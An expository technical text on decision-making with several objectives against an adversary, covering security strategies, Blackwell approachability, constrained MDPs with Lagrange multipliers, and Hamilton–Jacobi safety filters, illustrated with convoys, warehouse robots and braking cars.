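To write this as a set order, let V(p) contain every average outcome that strategy p allows and every pair of numbers at least as good as one of those outcomes. Then p′ is at least as good as p when V(p′) lies inside V(p). A strategy is minimal if no other strategy has a set strictly inside its own. With a single objective, V(p) is everything up to the worst expected loss, so the minimal strategies are von Neumann's minimax strategies.

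In the two-by-two game, the set order rules out p = 2/3, which can result in three hours and 3.67 units of harm, because the one-third lottery never results in more than two hours or 3.33 units of harm. The order can't rank row 2 against the one-third lottery, because row 2 can result in three hours, more than the lottery's maximum, but always results in less harm than the lottery's maximum of 3.33 units. The minimal strategies are the lotteries with p from 0 to 1/3, which are also the security strategies.

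Whole sets of outcomes need to be compared because it is hard to judge a strategy's safety from its best outcomes alone. *Remarks on the paper "Treatment of Set-Valued Robustness via Separation and Scalarization"* (2025) describes an older "vector approach", which pools the outcomes of all strategies and looks for undominated ones. In the two-by-two game, this would select row 1 because it can produce (0, 0), even though it can also produce (4, 4). *Set-based Robust Optimization of Uncertain Multiobjective Problems via Epigraphical Reformulations* (2022) uses comparisons between sets to define good solutions when the data are uncertain, so the idea is also useful outside games.

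### Where the two methods disagree

Hamel and Löhne adapt another game from Corley in which the choice of method does change the answer. Both numbers are again losses to the controller, and one can still read them as time and harm.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Row 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

If the controller plays row 1 with probability p, its average outcome is (p, 1 − p) against column 1 and (1 − p, 0) against column 2. Its security levels are therefore max(p, 1 − p) for time and 1 − p for harm. Raising p improves both levels until p reaches 1/2, after which the harm level keeps improving but the time level gets worse. The security strategies are therefore those with p ≥ 1/2, whereas the set order retains every strategy with p > 0.

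Two of these lotteries show why:

| Chance of row 1 | Against column 1 | Against column 2 | Security levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.75, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| 1/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Judged by security levels, p = 1/2 is much better. But when p = 1/4, the opponent can't inflict 0.75 on both objectives at once. If it mixes the columns so that the delay is 0.5, the harm is only 0.375. So p = 1/2 allows an outcome, (0.5, 0.5), that is worse than anything p = 1/4 allows at the same delay. But p = 1/4 allows more extreme losses on one objective at a time, so neither choice's set of possible outcomes contains the other's.

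The lottery p = 1/4 is the best choice if the controller eventually decides to give harm a weight of 0.4 and time a weight of 0.6. Its weighted loss is then 0.45 against either column, while the weighted loss with p = 1/2 can be as high as 0.5. For any weight α on harm between 0 and 1/2, the best chance of row 1 is (1 − 2α)/(2 − 3α), which is below 1/2, and the security approach has already excluded all of these lotteries.

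This is a serious objection, since the reason for avoiding weights was that nobody knew the exchange rate. A method for people who don't know the rate shouldn't discard the strategy they would want if they learned it. The set order never discards a lottery that is strictly the best for some set of weights. If V(p′) lies inside V(p), then the worst weighted loss of p′ is no higher than that of p under any set of weights, so p can't be the single best choice.

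Hamel and Löhne also prove that a minimal strategy never allows an average outcome that some available guarantee dominates. For example, the opponent cannot make the result of p = 1/4 worse than (0.5, 0.5) on one objective without making it better on the other. They conclude that security strategies are "very often too conservative".

I would not go quite that far.

That verdict doesn't always hold for a controller with a separate limit on each goal. If the average delay and the average harm must each stay below 0.6, p = 1/2 meets both limits but p = 1/4 doesn't.

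Another of Hamel and Löhne's examples shows what both methods offer that weights can't. Negative numbers are gains to the controller:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (0, 0) | (3, −3) |
| Row 2 | (−3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Row 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Row 3 always gives a loss of 1 on each objective. No choice of weights makes it optimal, because row 1's weighted loss is never positive when harm has at least half the weight, and row 2's is never positive when time does. But only row 3 guarantees that neither loss exceeds 1, so someone who couldn't survive a loss of 3 on either objective would have good reason to choose it. Row 3 is both a security strategy and a minimal one.

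The set order is harder to use than a menu of security levels. Hamel and Löhne use a linear programme to test each lottery in a grid, then show the decision maker the outcome sets of those that pass. In random games with at least four rows, columns and objectives, more than a thousand lotteries often passed. It is hard to choose among a thousand overlapping outcome sets, whereas a pair of guaranteed limits is easy to understand and to write into a contract.

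### Equilibrium strategies that don't fit together

Security strategies and minimal strategies have an advantage over Shapley's equilibria because a player can find them without knowing what the other player will do. Equilibria in single-payoff zero-sum games have this advantage too. If there are several, each player can pick its half of any one of them, and the two halves still form an equilibrium with the same value. Game theorists call this interchangeability. According to Hamel and Löhne, the economist Robert Aumann believed this property also held for Shapley's equilibria, but Corley found a counterexample.

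Their version of it uses the game in which p = 1/4 and p = 1/2 were compared. In one equilibrium, the controller plays row 1 and the opponent plays column 1, for a result of (1, 0). In another, the controller plays row 1 with probability 1/4 and the opponent plays column 1 with probability 3/4. If the controller follows the first equilibrium and the opponent follows the second, the result is (0.75, 0). The opponent could then raise the controller's delay to 1 by switching to column 1, without giving up anything, so these two strategies don't form an equilibrium. Ghose and Prasad conclude that reaching an equilibrium in these games takes some cooperation with the opponent, which is an odd thing to rely on when the opponent is an adversary.

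An equilibrium strategy may also protect its player very badly. In the same game, row 2 and column 1 form an equilibrium with a result of (0, 1), because the controller can't reduce the harm without adding delay, and the opponent can't add delay without reducing the harm. But row 2 is the least protective strategy available to the controller. Its security levels are (1, 1), and every other lottery improves on them and is also better in the set order.

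Two security strategies also don't necessarily form an equilibrium. Ghose and Prasad give a two-by-two game in which both players have a range of security strategies and no pair of them is an equilibrium in the strong sense. Acosta-Ortega and Rafels prove that, except in some degenerate games, some pair always forms a weak equilibrium, in which neither player can improve every objective at once. The two players' guarantees meet, as they do in von Neumann's theorem, only if the same pair of lotteries solves the game for each objective taken alone. Ghose and Prasad say this is rare. It doesn't happen in the game of delays and harms, where time and harm require different lotteries.

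### When the opponent can attack each goal separately

Puerto and Perea use axioms, conditions that any reasonable solution should satisfy, to choose a method. Some of these axioms are hard to dispute. If each player has only one action, the solution is the resulting payoff. Raising the losses in the table can't improve the solution for the controller. The solution doesn't change when a player gains an action that is no better for that player than a mix of existing ones.

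The important axiom, consistency, applies when an analyst merges two objectives into one. It requires that for any solution of the original game, there are positive weights for which the merged solution also solves the merged game. In that merged game, the opponent may choose a different column for each of the two objectives. Puerto and Perea prove that the guarantees of security strategies are the largest set of solutions that satisfies all these conditions, so any other rule that satisfies them can only select from among those guarantees.

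A small change to the consistency axiom leads to a different solution, so the result doesn't show that security levels are the right measure. If the opponent must use the same column for both objectives in the merged game, the axioms lead to what Puerto and Perea call extended minimax payoffs. They compare the two solutions in a game where the controller has one row and the opponent has two columns, with losses of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The only security payoff is (1, 1). The extended minimax payoffs are the mixtures of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the outcomes that can occur.

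So the case for security levels depends largely on whether the opponent has one choice to make or several. Puerto and Perea's example is a firm that cares about profit and public image and has to decide whether to advertise. Its rival separately decides whether to advertise, which affects profit, and how much to pollute, which affects image. The firm's two worst cases can therefore happen together, so its security levels are realistic. The same would be true of a convoy if the weather determined which column set the delay and an enemy determined which column set the harm. Row 2 could then result in both three hours of delay and three units of harm.

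## Limiting average harm and maximising performance under the limit

The controller can also limit average harm and look for the best performance under that limit. This helps because people can often say how much harm they can tolerate even when they can't say what a unit of harm is worth. For example, a drone operator knows how much charge the battery holds, and a doctor knows the highest dose a patient can take. The analysts who failed to convert losses into hours of delay might still have been able to say how many losses would leave the moving force unfit for the next battle.

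Weighting harm against performance is a clumsy method when designers already know what level of harm they are aiming for. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that no straightforward relation connects a weight to the harm the resulting policy does, so designers have to tune the weight.

### Forcing a long-run average into a target

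Suppose the controller plays the game of delays and harms every day, sees the opponent's column after each round, and wants its long-run average to settle in the box of outcomes with time ≤ 2 and harm ≤ 3. Blackwell's theorem shows that it can force this. Shimkin (2018), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, states the theorem in two equivalent forms. A closed convex target S is approachable if and only if either of these conditions holds:

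- For every lottery q that the opponent might use, the controller has a reply p whose expected outcome v(p, q) lies in S.
- For every direction u, the controller has a lottery p such that u · v(p, j) is no larger, in any column j, than the largest value of u · s in S.

The second condition is about half-spaces. A direction is a set of weights, and the line on which the weighted sum equals its largest value in the target set S touches the edge of S. The side of the line containing S is a half-space, and the controller needs one lottery that keeps the expected outcome in it whatever the opponent does. MIT's *Approachability in Two-Player Games* calls such a half-space "forceable".

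The box meets the first condition because the controller can reply with row 1 when column 1 is more likely and with row 2 otherwise. To check the half-spaces, let α be the weight on harm. The weighted loss inside the box is at most 2(1 − α) + 3α = 2 + α. The weighted game solved earlier has a worst loss of 2 when α is at most 1/2 and 1 + 2α when α is larger. Neither exceeds 2 + α, so the box also meets the half-space condition. The worst loss equals 2 + α when all the weight is on one objective.

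Blackwell's strategy turns the half-space condition into a rule of play. Before each round, the controller takes these steps:

1. It works out the average outcome so far.
2. If the average is in the target, it plays anything it likes.
3. If not, it finds the nearest point of the target and draws an arrow from there to the average.
4. It uses the arrow's components as weights, solves the resulting single-payoff game and plays the best lottery for it.

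If the average after 40 rounds is (2.3, 3.1), the nearest point of the box is its corner, (2, 3). The average exceeds the limits by 0.3 and 0.1, so the controller puts three quarters of the weight on time. With those weights it plays row 1 with probability 1/5, and the expected outcome is (2.4, 0.8) against column 1 or (1.6, 3.2) against column 2. Each outcome breaks one of the limits, but including it in the average reduces the distance to the box from 0.316 to 0.306 for column 1 or 0.301 for column 2.

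Weights therefore appear again, but they now indicate only which limit the controller has overrun by more, rather than a judgement of how bad harm is. They change from round to round.

The proof also shows how fast the average converges. Multiply the distance from the target by the number of rounds to get a total overrun. Each new outcome lies, in expectation, on the target's side of the line, so the square of the total overrun grows by at most ρ² per round, where ρ is the largest distance between two cells of the table. After T rounds the square is at most Tρ², and therefore:

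distance from the target ≤ ρ / √T

Garber and Massalha (2025), in *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, describe 1/√T as the optimal rate, but it is still slow. The two cells farthest apart here are (0, 0) and (4, 4), which makes ρ about 5.66, so the bound is 0.57 after 100 rounds and 0.057 after 10,000. These figures average over the controller's lotteries, and randomness in the actual draws adds an error that shrinks at the same rate.

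Finding the nearest point can be hard when the target has a complicated shape, as *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) also notes. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2013) avoids this step. Its controller keeps a second record, of imaginary outcomes. In each round the controller solves the weighted game for both sides, works out its reply to the opponent's best lottery, and records the expected outcome of that reply, which is in the target by construction. It then steers the real average towards the average of the imaginary outcomes. The ρ/√T bound still holds.

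### What repetition adds

In a single play, the controller can guarantee expected losses of (2, 3.33), (3, 3) or something in between. Over many plays it can guarantee (2, 3), which has the lower delay and the lower harm of those two options. It can't guarantee less of either, because an opponent who tosses a fair coin keeps the delay at two hours and one who always plays column 2 keeps the harm at three units or more.

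The improvement is possible because the two worst cases need different columns. An opponent who plays column 1 against row 2 adds an hour to the time overrun but leaves harm two units below its limit, so the controller can play row 1 more often. No such improvement is possible with one objective. As *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) explains, a player can force a single expected payoff under a ceiling in one step if the ceiling is at or above the value of the game, and otherwise can't force it at all.

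The corner of the box still overstates the danger, much as security levels do. The controller's replies produce only outcomes between (1, 3) and (2, 2) or between (2, 2) and (0, 0). Bernstein and Shimkin show that a player can approach the smallest convex set that contains the outcomes of its replies. Every outcome in that set satisfies time + harm ≤ 4, so the controller can add this inequality as a third limit, which rules out a long-run average of two hours and three units of harm.

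### Staying within a limit from the first round

Blackwell's strategy can let the average fall outside the target in the early rounds. Even later, the total overrun may keep growing while the average converges, and the bound allows a total of 566 after 10,000 rounds. A guarantee on the long-run average therefore doesn't protect an investment firm from going bankrupt in its first year.

Fournier, Kuperwasser and colleagues (2018), in *Approachability with Constraints*, ask when a player can drive the average to a target A without ever letting it leave an allowed set D. The player must be able to approach the part of A that lies in D. The player also needs a safe action, one whose outcome is in D whatever the opponent does, because the average after one round is the first outcome. They prove that these two conditions are enough if D is convex and open (excludes its boundary).

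The strategy follows Blackwell's until the average gets close to the edge of D, then plays the safe action until there is room again. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, "close" means within 3/t after t rounds, which is further than the next round can move the average. The safe action pulls the average inwards, so the player needs it in only about √t of the first t rounds, and the average converges as fast as it would without the constraint. If the safe action left the average exactly on the edge, the player would have no room for a first risky move.

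Row 2 never does more than three units of harm, so the controller can keep the average harm below 3.1 after every round while it brings the long-run average into the box. It can't also keep the average delay below, say, 2.5 hours after every round, because the delay in the first round can be three hours with row 2 and four with row 1.

### Doing well under the limit

Reaching the box is a modest goal. Against an opponent who plays column 1 nine times in ten, the controller could average 0.4 hours and 0.4 units by always playing row 1, yet Blackwell's strategy would still succeed if it averaged two hours and three units. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (2026) argues more generally that a worst-case guarantee can be too restrictive in practice.

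Bernstein and Shimkin discuss a more ambitious goal, regret minimisation with side constraints. Regret is the gap between a player's result and the result of the best fixed lottery against the actions the opponent actually took. Under a side constraint, the comparison includes only lotteries that would have respected the limit. In the two-by-two game, with harm limited to three units, the controller can reduce its long-run regret on delay to zero, because the row that saves time against known odds never does more than three units of expected harm.

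In other games no strategy can do this, as Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009. A made-up example shows why. Each day a convoy goes either slowly, which loses an hour but does no harm, or fast, which loses no time but does two units of harm if there is an ambush. The limit on average harm is half a unit a day. For the first 100 days, the opponent sets an ambush on a random half of the days. The convoy can go fast on only half of the 100 days, so it loses about 50 hours. Then the ambushes stop for 100 days.

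Over the whole period, ambushes happened on a quarter of the days. A convoy that always went fast would have averaged exactly half a unit of harm and lost no time. But if the ambushes had continued, going fast every day would have caused twice the permitted harm, and nobody could have known on day 50 whether they would stop.

A player can always meet a weaker benchmark, which allows for the possibility that the opponent's record came in phases like these. In the example, this benchmark permits an average delay of 15 minutes a day, which is how much time the convoy lost.

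### Limits when choices follow one another

A basic constrained MDP has no opponent, and the controller knows the transition probabilities. The controller's expected total harm must not exceed a limit d.

The standard solution works with an occupancy measure, written x(s, a), which is the share of its time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. Later steps usually count for less, by a factor of γ per step. These shares are convenient because the expected reward and the expected harm are both plain weighted sums of them. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the resulting linear programme, which with one limit is:

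maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) subject to

Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s

x(s, a) ≥ 0

Here r is the reward and c the harm from each action, ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P gives the transition probabilities. The factor 1 − γ converts the limit from a total into a share. The balance condition in the third line requires the time spent in a state to match the rate at which the policy starts or arrives there. The controller recovers the policy by dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state, which gives the probability of each action. The programme is practical when the numbers of states and actions are moderate.

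The best policy may have to randomise. Take a warehouse robot that has only one state and chooses its speed each hour, with a limit of two near-misses an hour on average:

| Speed | Parcels per hour | Near-misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 |
| Slow | 6 | 1 |

The robot breaks the limit if it always goes fast, and uses only half of it if it always goes slowly. Its best option within the limit is to go fast a third of the time, which gives exactly two near-misses and 7.33 parcels an hour.

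### A price that stands in for the limit

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of harm above it:

L(policy, λ) = reward − λ × (harm − limit)

The objective subtracts λ for each unit of average harm above the limit and adds λ for each unit below it. With λ fixed, the problem is a plain MDP in which the reward for each action is r − λc, so ordinary methods can solve it.

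| Price per near-miss | Value of going fast | Value of going slowly | Robot's choice | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | fast | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | fast | 8 |
| 4/3 | 7.33 | 7.33 | either | 7.33 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | slow | 8 |

A policy that obeys the limit incurs no penalty, so the best value at any penalty rate is at least what the robot can achieve within the limit. Each penalty rate therefore gives an upper bound on the true optimum, and the duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and that optimum. Here the lowest bound is 7.33, at a penalty of 4/3 of a parcel per near-miss, which equals the optimum, so the gap is zero.

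Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero in constrained MDPs with known odds, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). This isn't obvious, because the expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. Their proof uses the fact that occupancy measures form a convex set. The average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose reward and harm are the averages of the other two policies' reward and harm. The graph of the best reward against the limit is therefore concave, so at any point a straight line can touch it from above, and the slope of that line is the penalty per unit of harm.

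The proof fails without mixing. If the robot had to choose one speed and keep to it, it could manage at most six parcels an hour within the limit. The lowest upper bound would still be 7.33, leaving a gap of 1.33.

Programs that learn usually store their policy in a neural network, which can represent some policies only roughly. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss in performance is small if the network can come close to any policy, though the error grows as the distant future counts for more. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves that the gap is zero for a class of problems without discounting, in which only the long-run average matters. The odds must be known, however, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example that has a gap once they are uncertain.

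Choosing a limit still means putting a value on avoiding harm. The robot's owner is giving up 4/3 of a parcel for each near-miss avoided, and might think that far too little or far too much. But the solution includes this figure, so an owner who dislikes it can change the limit.

### Adjusting the price

In practice, a program finds the price by trial and error. After each stretch of operation it applies this rule, where η is a small step size:

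new price = max(0, old price + η × (harm − limit))

Each fast hour raises the robot's weight on harm by 2η, and each slow hour lowers it by η. Once the weight is near 4/3, the robot switches between fast and slow, going fast about one hour in three, which is the right proportion. As in Blackwell's strategy, harm counts for more the further the controller has exceeded the limit.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a controller that keeps applying this rule satisfies every limit in the long run with probability one. The controller's average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible, where B is the most that the harm in one step can differ from the limit.

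The controller must keep updating the Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight on harm. If the robot's owner fixes the multiplier, the robot will either always go fast or always go slowly, except at exactly 4/3, where it has no reason to prefer the right mixture to any other. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a less artificial example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. No fixed weights teach it to do that, even though the duality gap is zero. They solve this by treating the multiplier as part of the state. The agent learns in training what to do at every value of the multiplier, and keeps updating the multiplier after training ends.

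This makes a zero duality gap somewhat less useful in practice, because the right Lagrange multiplier gives the optimal value but may not determine how the controller should act.

### Harm done while learning

A program that doesn't know the transition odds has to experiment, and may break the limit while it does. The amount of harm reported depends on how it is counted. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) explains that many guarantees cover a signed sum, in which an over-cautious episode cancels an unsafe one. The warehouse robot exceeds its limit by two in each fast hour and stays one below it in each of two slow hours, so its signed sum stays near zero. If only the overruns count, the total is about 2,000 after 3,000 hours and keeps growing.

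*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* gives an algorithm whose regret and violation over T steps grow like T^(2/3), where the previous best was T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of about 32,000 after a million steps. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), the algorithm aims for a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes the margin as it learns. Its total violation then hardly grows, even though staying under the limit at one time doesn't offset exceeding it at another, and its policy settles instead of switching back and forth.

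When an adversary changes the rewards between episodes, each episode has its own best policy, so the usual argument from a zero gap no longer separates regret from violation. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) bounds both with a different argument.

Some algorithms avoid violations altogether, but they need prior knowledge about what is safe. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, assume that the program is given one policy known to meet the limit with a margin. The program estimates reward optimistically, which encourages exploration, and safety pessimistically, which restricts exploration to policies that the data support as safe. When it has too little data to confirm that even the known policy is safe, it plays that policy to collect more. With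 high probability it stays within the limit in every episode, and its regret over K episodes grows like √K. The regret is larger when the known policy's margin is thinner.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to several objectives at once. Their basic method requires a known safe policy and the amount of harm that policy does. Given only the policy, the method can estimate the harm cautiously and still avoid violations. Given neither, it has to break the limit at first, but the total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. They suggest a cautious rule-based controller as the known policy for a self-driving car. That seems reasonable for a car, which can usually slow down, but it is harder to name a safe starting policy for a convoy that an enemy is trying to reach.

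### Bursts of harm

An average limit doesn't control when the harm happens. Suppose the opponent plays column 1 for 1,000 rounds while the controller plays row 1, which causes no delay or harm. The opponent then switches to column 2. The controller could continue with row 1 for another 1,000 rounds, suffer four hours of delay and four units of harm in each, and finish with an average of (2, 2). Blackwell's strategy permits this because the average never leaves the box, and any action is allowed while the average is inside it. A controller that also minimised its regret would change rows much sooner, but the limit doesn't require this.

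Discounting creates a different loophole: a policy can meet its limit by postponing harm. With γ = 0.99, a unit of harm 300 steps ahead counts for only 0.05 of a unit today.

Limits on each episode prevent low harm in some episodes from offsetting high harm in others. Kitamura and colleagues use the example of a drone, which can safely draw a lot of power for a short time but must not empty its battery. A limit on each flight suits this danger better than a limit on power at every moment, which would be needlessly strict, or a limit averaged over many flights, which would let some of them end in a crash.

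However, their limit, like those of Li and colleagues, applies to expected harm. A policy that does 3,000 units of harm in one episode out of a thousand, and none otherwise, has an expected harm of three units per episode. "Zero violation" in these results means that every policy the program runs has an expected harm within the limit, but a single flight can still do a lot of harm.

Chance constraints account for luck by requiring harm to stay under the limit with a stated probability. In a single play of the two-by-two game, harm exceeds three units only if the controller plays row 1 and the opponent plays column 2. If the chance of this must be at most 10%, the controller can play row 1 no more than 10% of the time, and the lowest expected delay it can guarantee is 2.7 hours.

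*Robust Chance-Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (Madani, Lisser and Toffano, 2026) studies games in which the limits depend on random quantities. It shows that the allowed strategies still form a convex set under several assumptions about the randomness, so the game keeps a value that standard methods can compute. A player who knows less about the distribution of harm must leave a larger margin. To stay under a limit with 95% probability, the player must keep mean harm at least 1.64 standard deviations below the limit if they know that harm is normally distributed, and at least 4.36 if they know only the mean and standard deviation.

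A chance constraint still doesn't limit how bad the worst cases are. In the remaining 5% of cases, the harm might be slightly over the limit, or the whole convoy might be lost. Some limits also have to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues mention robot motors, which can be permanently damaged by exceeding their maximum torque once.

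## Ruling out unsafe states before performance is considered

A designer who believes that no gain in speed justifies a collision can give safety strict priority and use performance only to choose between safe actions. A limit on average harm can still allow a convoy to lose every vehicle on its first trip, and if harm carries only a finite penalty, a large enough gain in performance can outweigh a disaster.

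In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) make this case for robots that learn by trial and error. A crash can injure someone, and it can end the training by wrecking the robot. Earlier teams used a human pilot ready to take over, an empty test track or a safety net, but robots in ordinary use can't depend on these precautions.

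*Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) will hit a wall 30 m ahead if its brakes can slow it by only 6 m/s each second. So besides the collision itself, the controller has to rule out this state and every state that leads to it whatever the driver does.

### How much room a car needs to stop

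A car's stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. At 20 m/s with 6 m/s² of braking, that is 400/12, or 33.3 m. Suppose a disturbance, such as a downhill slope the car can't measure, can reduce the braking by up to 2 m/s². In the worst case, the car brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 50 m to stop. To stop within 33.3 m, it can then go no faster than √(2 × 4 × 33.3), or 16.3 m/s.

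| Braking the disturbance can remove | Room needed at 20 m/s | Safe speed at 33.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 33.3 m | 20 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 40 m | 18.3 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 50 m | 16.3 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | 14.1 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 100 m | 11.5 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 200 m | 8.2 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | no distance is enough | 0 m/s |

Each additional 1 m/s² of assumed disturbance adds more to the distance the car needs to stop. The first adds less than 7 m, while going from 4 to 5 m/s² adds 100 m. When the disturbance equals the car's maximum braking, the car can't slow down, so it eventually reaches the wall from any distance and no moving state is safe. A guarantee for a fixed period is easier to meet. Even then, a car doing 20 m/s is safe for the next ten seconds if the wall is more than 200 m away.

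### A game about the worst moment

To extend this reasoning beyond cars and walls, control engineers write safety as a differential game. They choose a margin l(x), a number that is negative when the state x is a failure and positive when it is acceptable. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall. The payoff of the game is the smallest margin ever reached:

payoff = minimum over all times t of l(state at time t)

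The controller acts to increase this number and the disturbance acts to reduce it. The score depends on the worst moment of the drive, not the average, so a ten-hour drive that stays 100 m from every obstacle and then ends one metre inside a wall scores −1, while a car that always passes walls with ten centimetres to spare scores 0.1.

The value function V(x) is the payoff from state x when both sides play as well as they can. If the disturbance can remove 2 m/s² of braking, the car's value function is:

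V = distance to the wall − speed² / 8

At 33.3 m and 20 m/s this gives −16.7, so the car would need another 16.7 m. The safe set is every state where V is zero or more. Because V assumes the worst disturbance within the bounds, the guarantee also covers every weaker one.

A schoolbook formula is enough for the car. For most systems, engineers have to find V by solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. For a game that ends at time T, the equation is:

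min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0

with V(x, T) = l(x)

Here u is the control, w is the disturbance, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. Each part has a job:

- ∇V lists how much V changes with each component of the state, so ∇V · f is the speed at which the guaranteed margin grows or shrinks.
- The disturbance picks the w that makes this speed lowest, and the controller picks the u for which that lowest speed is highest.
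- ∂V/∂t accounts for the clock. As T approaches, there is less time for anything to go wrong.
- l(x) − V can't be negative, because the present moment counts towards the minimum. A car one metre from a wall can't have a guaranteed margin of two metres.
- The outer minimum is zero, so neither part is ever negative and at least one of them is zero. Either the worst moment is now, and V equals the present margin, or it lies ahead, and best play by both sides keeps V constant until it comes.

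The car's formula passes this test. Over a long enough period, V stops depending on t, so ∂V/∂t is zero. At 20 m/s, the guaranteed margin changes at −20 + 5(u − w) m/s, where u is the braking deceleration and w is the deceleration lost to the slope. Full braking against the steepest slope gives −20 + 5 × 4 = 0, as required. The guaranteed margin may shrink at 10 m/s if the driver brakes at only 4 m/s², and it grows at 10 m/s if the driver brakes fully on a flat road.

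Many value functions have creases, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good, and ∇V doesn't exist there. Mathematicians therefore work with viscosity solutions, a wider class of solutions that allows creases. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, prove under fairly weak assumptions that the value function is the equation's only viscosity solution, so solving the equation in this sense gives the value function.

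### Who sees whose move

The order of "max" and "min" in the equation matters. The controller moves and the disturbance replies, so the disturbance knows the controller's current action. It doesn't know future actions. Theorists call its rule for replying a non-anticipative strategy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the same game for a controller that acts in steps:

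V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) }

They describe the disturbance's position as an "informational advantage", which can be large. In the single-payoff game of delays, an opponent who sees the row first raises the best guarantee from two hours to three.

In the car example, moving second gives no advantage. Braking and slope enter the rate −20 + 5(u − w) as separate terms, so full braking is best against any slope and the steepest slope is worst for any braking. When the order of moves makes no difference in this way, a game satisfies Isaacs' condition. Fisac and colleagues guarantee the condition by assuming that the control and the disturbance affect the system separately. In a penalty kick, by contrast, the goalkeeper's best dive depends on the direction of the shot, so whoever moves second wins.

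*Hamilton-Jacobi Equations for Two Classes of State-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Lee and Tomlin, 2021) defines a separate value for each order of play. It also clarifies that the side that reacts at each instant must choose its rule for reacting before the game starts, without knowing what the other side will do.

### Letting any controller act until the edge

Once an engineer has V, safety needs no further say in most states. Fisac and colleagues use this rule:

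- If V(x) > 0, take whatever action the performance controller wants.
- Otherwise, take the action that is safest against the worst disturbance.

Engineers call this a "least restrictive" safety filter because it intervenes only at the edge of the safe set. It works with any performance controller, even one that has barely started learning. In one experiment, a small quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass.

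Switching at the edge can make the brakes go on and off repeatedly. Suppose the car is coasting towards the wall at 20 m/s and there is no slope after all. The filter does nothing until 50 m and then brakes fully. Because the braking works better than in the worst case the filter allows for, V rises above zero at once and the filter hands back control. The car coasts until V falls to zero, and the filter brakes again. At that speed the car would brake about two thirds of the time, in rapid bursts. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists rules for returning control among the requirements of a good filter, along with enough lead time for delays in sensing and switching. If the filter takes half a second to react, the steepest slope can speed the coasting car up to 21 m/s in the meantime, so the filter has to act at about 65 m instead of 50 m.

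Control barrier functions make the intervention gradual. They limit how fast V may fall, and the limit tightens as V approaches zero. The filter then picks the permitted action nearest to the one the performance controller proposed. If an engineer requires, for example, that V never falls by more than half its current value per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s must brake at 6 − V/10 m/s² or more. It may coast at 110 m, where V is 60, but it must brake at 3 m/s² or more at 80 m and fully at 50 m.

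Oh and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter on a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 36 dimensions, while a learned opponent tried to make it fail. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 16% of the time without a filter, 38% with the switching filter and 100% with the gradual one. The switching filter also often kept the robot from making progress. In theory, a switching filter with the exact value function never fails from a safe start, but the 38% result shows that this guarantee can fail when the program has only learned an approximation. The gradual filter's perfect score doesn't guarantee safety either, since 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of several per cent.

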